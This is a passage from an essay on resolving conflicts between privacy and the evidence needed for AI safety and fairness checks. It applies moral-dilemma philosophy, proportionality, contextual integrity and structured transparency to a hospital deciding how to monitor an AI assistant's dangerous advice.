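| Restrict the system | ChatGPT treats users of uncertain age as teenagers | Lost usefulness | Users whom the limits didn't need to cover |

Dropping the demand for evidence does more harm than it appears to, because nobody then collects the information that would reveal the harm. News outlets report the theft of a file of customers' races, but a borrower whom a biased model turned down usually never finds out why. Politicians and company lawyers therefore hear much more about leaks than about missed discrimination.

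The drawbacks of restricting the system are more visible, and customers complain about them, which gives the provider a reason to pay for a better check. The provider would not have that reason if it were allowed to go without the evidence.

It makes sense to look first for other evidence or a way to compute only the answer, since either can leave both properties intact. The remaining options require someone to accept more exposure, extend more trust or give up some safety. Many real arrangements combine several of these options. Britain's testing defence, for example, combines a narrow exception with a restriction to authorised insiders.

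### Rules that are consistent but still collide

The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in her 1980 paper *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* that a clash between two rules doesn't show that they were badly written. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* quotes her test, under which a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world where people could obey all of them in all circumstances. A promise to meet a student and a duty to help accident victims pass this test, because there might have been no accident.

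*Interpersonal Moral Conflicts* (McConnell, 1988) applies the test to two duties about information. A defence lawyer must keep her client's confidences, but she must also tell the court if her client lies under oath. She could honour both duties in a world where clients never lied, but McConnell writes that this is "no comfort" to a lawyer whose client has just lied. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, she must put candour to the court first, though clients may then tell their lawyers less.

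The AI provider that promises total secrecy but must report would-be bomb makers also passes Marcus's test, because it's possible that nobody will ever ask it about bombs. But a safety property is a guarantee, and the guarantee to report matters only when somebody does ask. Designers therefore need a stricter test, under which the provider must be able to obey both rules in every situation it is likely to meet. Some pairs of rules fail even Marcus's test. For example, a bank can't publish its exact approval rates and also protect them with differential privacy, whoever its applicants are.

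Marcus concluded that because consistent rules can still conflict, people should arrange their lives and institutions to make conflicts as rare as possible. For duties about information, they have to do most of this before anyone collects or deletes anything. If a company's lawyers write its privacy promise while its security team separately writes its monitoring policy, the company can easily make two promises when it can keep only one. Philosophers have long treated dilemmas that people bring on themselves as a special case, and many conflicts within AI companies' policies are of this kind.

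In *Conflict Avoidance in Constitutional Law*, the legal scholars Barzun and Gilbert propose a similar idea for judges. They argue that when the law gives no clear answer, a court should rule against the party that could more easily have avoided the conflict. Suppose a school disciplines a student for wearing a Confederate flag shirt. The court would ask whether she could have expressed herself some other way, and whether the school could have kept order without banning the flag. *Second-Order Decisions in Rights Conflicts*, a response to their article, points out that this way of settling hard cases is meant to prevent more of them.

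An AI provider would often lose under this principle, because it writes both the promise to its customers and the software that checks them. That seems fair, but ease of avoidance can be a poor guide to fairness. A woman can easily avoid a conflict with a biased lender by not applying for a loan, but she shouldn't have to. Barzun and Gilbert accept that their principle isn't neutral between values and can't resolve every hard case.

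### What the losing duty leaves behind

Bernard Williams argued in 1965 that a duty doesn't disappear when another one outweighs it. The usual illustration is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. Whichever he chose, it would be appropriate for him to feel bad about not doing the other. Philosophers call this feeling a moral remainder or residue. Williams took it as evidence that moral conflicts are real and that working out what to do doesn't make them go away.

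His critics accept the feeling but dispute what it proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg with too little anaesthetic. The medic will deeply regret the pain but has done nothing wrong. Regret therefore doesn't show that somebody broke a duty, and insisting that Sartre's student should feel guilt rather than regret assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that was overridden.

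An organisation can apply Williams's idea without settling this dispute. The earlier philosopher W. D. Ross observed that someone who breaks a minor promise in order to help a person in need should still make it up to the person they promised. Similarly, a company that overrides its users' privacy for a good reason can look at as little as possible, tell them what it did and compensate anyone it harms. When fairness gives way because a government stops lenders from asking about race, the government could pay for independent studies of lending, as Congress did when it ordered the Federal Reserve's study of credit scores.

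Cholbi (2016), in *The denial of moral dilemmas as a regulative ideal*, suggests deliberating as if every moral conflict has a solution, without claiming to know that it does. This is good advice for engineers. The Boston pay study would never have started if its organisers had given up when nobody would hold the payrolls. The advice is less useful when somebody has proved two requirements incompatible, as Agarwal did for privacy and guaranteed fairness. It is then better to work on changing one of the requirements.

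### A hospital with an AI assistant

Suppose a hospital gives its doctors and nurses an AI assistant that reads a patient's notes and answers questions about treatment. The assistant gives 20,000 answers a week, and 20 of them are dangerous. The hospital wants to catch these, but the notes are confidential. Reading the answers alone isn't enough, because advice to give penicillin is fine for most patients but could kill one who is allergic.

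The supplier offers to copy every conversation, including the notes, to its own offices, where its software and staff would check them. This would catch 19 of the 20 dangerous answers. The hospital could instead run simpler software on its own computers and have its pharmacists read whatever it flags. That software would catch 16 of the 20 and wrongly flag 1% of the safe answers, so the pharmacists would read about 216 conversations a week. If they read 216 at random, they would find a dangerous answer only about once every five weeks.

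The hospital should also test the assistant on invented patients, which exposes no real patient's information. But real notes have abbreviations, contradictions and missing pages that the people who write the tests may not think of, so these tests can't replace monitoring.

### Weighing it up: proportionality

European courts use a proportionality test to decide whether a measure may limit a fundamental right such as privacy. The measure must have a legitimate aim, which patient safety clearly is. The court then considers three questions:

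1. Is the measure suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve the aim? Both kinds of review do.
2. Is it necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure would work as well? In-house review is less intrusive than supplier review, but it catches 16 dangerous answers rather than 19. Strictly speaking, it doesn't work as well, so supplier review survives this step.
3. Is the benefit worth the intrusion? Supplier review would catch three more dangerous answers a week, but at the price of sending 20,000 confidential conversations to a company.

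The EU's Court of Justice applied the test to stored data in 2014, when it struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep records of calls and messages for at least six months. The court accepted that the records were useful for investigating serious crime, but objected that the directive covered practically everybody, including people with no link to any crime, and put few limits on who could see the data.

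Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher, tried to give the balancing step a clear structure with a formula. Adapted to the hospital, it is

weight of privacy relative to safety = (Iₚ × Aₚ × Rₚ) / (Iₛ × Aₛ × Rₛ)

I is how badly the decision would harm each interest, scored as 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious). A is the interest's importance in the abstract. R is how reliable the facts are, scored as 1 (reliable), ½ (plausible) or ¼ (not obviously false). Privacy takes priority if the result is above 1.

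Suppose privacy and safety are equally important in the abstract, so the two A's cancel. In-house review would certainly intrude on privacy, but only lightly, which gives 1 × 1 = 1. Going without any review would seriously harm safety, but the evidence for that is only plausible so far, which gives 4 × ½ = 2. The ratio is ½, so the hospital should go ahead with in-house review. Switching to supplier review would certainly be a serious intrusion (4 × 1 = 4), while forgoing its three extra catches would plausibly do moderate harm (2 × ½ = 1). The ratio is 4, so the notes should stay in the hospital.

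The numbers look more objective than they are. A nurse with HIV who is treated where she works might consider it a serious intrusion for colleagues to read her notes. Her rating would raise the result for in-house review from ½ to 2, so privacy would take priority. People can use the formula to find exactly where they disagree, but not to determine who is right. The US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia compared balancing to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". Barzun and Gilbert add that when judges balance political interests under a vague constitutional text, people find it harder to believe that the judges are impartial.

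Conflicts over evidence pose an extra problem for this test. To justify monitoring, the hospital needs to know how often the assistant gives dangerous advice, but it can't find that out while confidentiality rules out monitoring. A three-month trial of in-house review would be a reasonable way to start. If the pharmacists find many dangerous answers, R goes up and the case for monitoring gets stronger.

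### Who should receive the notes: contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed a theory of privacy called contextual integrity. As Trask and colleagues summarise it, people care less about restricting access to information than about ensuring that it flows appropriately. Each part of social life, such as medicine or education, has its own norms for how information should flow. A patient who tells a doctor about her drinking expects the nurses to know, but not her employer.

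Nissenbaum describes any flow of information by whose information it is, what kind it is, who sends it, who receives it and on what terms. The hospital's options look like this:

| | Ordinary care | Supplier review | In-house review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The patient | The patient | The patient |
| Information | Notes | Notes and the assistant's answers | Notes and the assistant's answers |
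| Sender | The patient and treating staff | The hospital | Treating staff |
| Recipient | Treating staff | A company's staff | The hospital's pharmacists |
| Terms | In confidence, for the patient's care | Under contract, to check a product | In confidence, to keep care safe |

In-house review is close to what hospitals already do, since their pharmacists routinely check prescriptions against patients' records. Supplier review breaks an existing norm because it changes who receives the information and on what terms. Nissenbaum counts that against it, but not decisively, because a new flow of information may serve the purposes of medicine better than the old one. The supplier could argue that, because it serves 50 hospitals, it would notice a rare fault long before any one of them did.

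People can disagree about what the norms are. In 2015 the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, began giving the AI company DeepMind records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app that detects kidney injury. The Royal Free regarded this as part of caring for its patients. In 2017 the UK's data protection regulator found that it had broken the law, partly because patients wouldn't have expected this use of their records. The regulator also doubted that a safety test needed so many records.

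Critics find the theory too conservative because it starts from existing norms, which may be bad. Some hospitals, for example, have had a strong custom of keeping mistakes quiet, and monitoring ought to break it. The theory also gives little help with quantities. It can explain why a pharmacist is a better recipient than an engineer, but it can't determine whether the pharmacist should read 200 or 2,000 conversations a week.

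### Building the flow: structured transparency

Once the hospital has decided who should learn what, it needs a way to enforce the decision. Trask and colleagues call this structured transparency and divide it into five parts. For in-house review, they might work as follows:

- Input privacy means that people can process information without seeing it. The supplier can provide the checking software, but it runs on the hospital's computers and sends no notes back.
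- Output privacy means that nobody can work backwards from the results to a patient. The supplier gets monthly totals for each type of error, with noise added or small numbers left out.
- Input verification means that the supplier can trust the data behind the totals. The assistant could sign each answer as it produces it, so the hospital couldn't quietly leave out a bad week.
- Output verification means that everyone can confirm that the agreed software ran correctly. A secure enclave could prove this.
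- Flow governance determines who may change the arrangement. The software could refuse any new search unless the hospital and a patients' representative both approve it, like a safe-deposit box that needs two keys.

This is much more precise than a promise of confidentiality, and the supplier could add up the totals to get some of what it wanted from seeing 50 hospitals. But to show the supplier why the assistant made a mistake, a pharmacist would have to write a fictional case meant to reproduce the mistake, and might leave out the detail that caused it.

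Trask and colleagues acknowledge a bigger limitation. Their framework covers how to control information but leaves open what that control should be used for. They call the tools "morally agnostic" and ask whom a given information flow is ideal for. For example, the hospital's managers could use the same system to rank nurses by how often they ask the assistant basic questions, without exposing any patient's data.

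In a similar check, Apple wanted to know whether some groups of people had more trouble than others adding an identity card to their iPhones. People had to opt in, the phones did the calculations themselves and added noise to protect their owners' privacy, and Apple kept the data for no more than 90 days. Partnership on AI, whose members include Apple, asked outside experts to discuss the method for *Eyes Off My Data*. The experts approved of several of Apple's choices, but concluded that protecting the data wasn't enough to deal with the risks of collecting it, let alone the harm from biased algorithms. A company also has to decide what it means by fairness, and provide the staff and money to achieve it.

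The hospital faces the same problem with the word "dangerous". If the supplier defines it as advice that would kill a patient, the monthly totals will look excellent but omit advice that put a patient in intensive care for a week.

### Who decides?

McConnell distinguishes dilemmas that face one person from conflicts between people who each have a duty. In Sophocles' play, Antigone ought to bury her brother, and Creon, the king, ought to keep his word and prevent it. Each can do their duty, but they can't both succeed. Regulators with different mandates can end up in the same position even when both are doing their jobs properly. A medical device regulator might order the supplier to report dangerous advice with full clinical details, while a privacy regulator forbids the hospital to hand those details over.

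Neither regulator can resolve this alone, because neither controls what the other does. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with such an overlap in 2023, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority. It held that the authority could consider whether Meta had broken privacy law, but had to consult the privacy regulators and couldn't contradict their decisions. This prevents contradictory orders by giving privacy regulators the last word on privacy. But a regulator whose only task is to protect privacy may give too little weight to the people a lack of evidence will hurt.

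A legislature has a public mandate to weigh both interests, but it is slow and can't examine every hospital's software. England and Wales divide the work sensibly for patients' records. Parliament has passed a law that allows confidentiality to be set aside for medical purposes, and a standing committee that includes lay members advises on each application. Applicants must explain why they can't ask for consent or use anonymous data, and must report back every year. A similar committee could decide on access to AI conversations, which may be just as intimate as medical notes.

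Companies now make many of these decisions with their largest customers, as Anthropic did with its plan for customer-held logs. The people an undetected attack would harm aren't parties to those contracts. Commercial pressure can improve privacy quickly, as it did in Anthropic's case, but it is less reliable at protecting people who aren't customers.

Affected people should therefore have some say, but giving each of them a veto causes problems. Suppose 5% of the hospital's patients refuse to let pharmacists read their conversations, and many of them have HIV. HIV drugs interact badly with many other medicines, so the pharmacists would miss many of the conversations in which bad advice is especially dangerous. A report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, raises the same concern about letting people opt out of bias tests, according to the IAPP. Instead, a panel of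 patients could agree on rules for everyone and require the hospital to offer alternatives to people with particular worries. For example, a pharmacist at another hospital could review the notes of the nurse who doesn't want her colleagues to read them.

### When exceptions outgrow their purpose

Narrow exceptions tend to widen because an organisation that has paid to collect data for one purpose can use it for another at very little extra cost.

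Singapore launched a contact-tracing app called TraceTogether in March 2020, and a minister promised the public that the government would use the data only to trace COVID-19 infections. By January 2021, nearly 80% of residents had joined. Another minister then told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations, because the criminal procedure code let them demand any data. They had already used this power in a murder case. After a public outcry, parliament passed a law in February 2021 that limited police use to seven categories of serious crime, which still allowed much more than the original promise.

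Legislators can also widen exceptions openly, by debating and passing new laws. In 2003 the EU began running Eurodac, a database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, to work out which country should handle each claim. A 2013 law let police search it for suspects in terrorism and other serious crimes. A 2024 law added facial images and lowered the minimum age for collecting data from 14 to six. Each change had a plausible justification, but the people in the database couldn't vote on any of them.

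Singapore's promise failed because it left the police's general powers in place. Germany's toll law for lorries on motorways overrode those powers by barring anyone from using or seizing the toll data under any other law. As a result, when a lorry driver shot at hundreds of vehicles on German motorways over several years until 2013, the police couldn't search the toll records for him. They had to set up their own number-plate cameras to catch him.

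A new use can be justified, and somebody investigating a murder has a strong claim to useful evidence. But whoever approved the first use should also have to approve the new one, after hearing from the people it affects. The hospital's rules could forbid using the pharmacists' findings to discipline staff or settle insurance claims, although only legislation could stop a court from ordering the hospital to produce them. The hospital can also delete conversations soon after the pharmacists have read them, so that there is less for anyone to demand.

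Permission for the review could expire after a year unless the patients' panel renews it, so the hospital would have to justify the review again. The panel could base its decision on how many conversations the pharmacists read and how many dangerous answers they found. If they found almost none, either the assistant has become safer or the software has stopped recognising the assistant's mistakes. The pharmacists could find out which by planting some dangerous answers about invented patients and counting how many the software flags.
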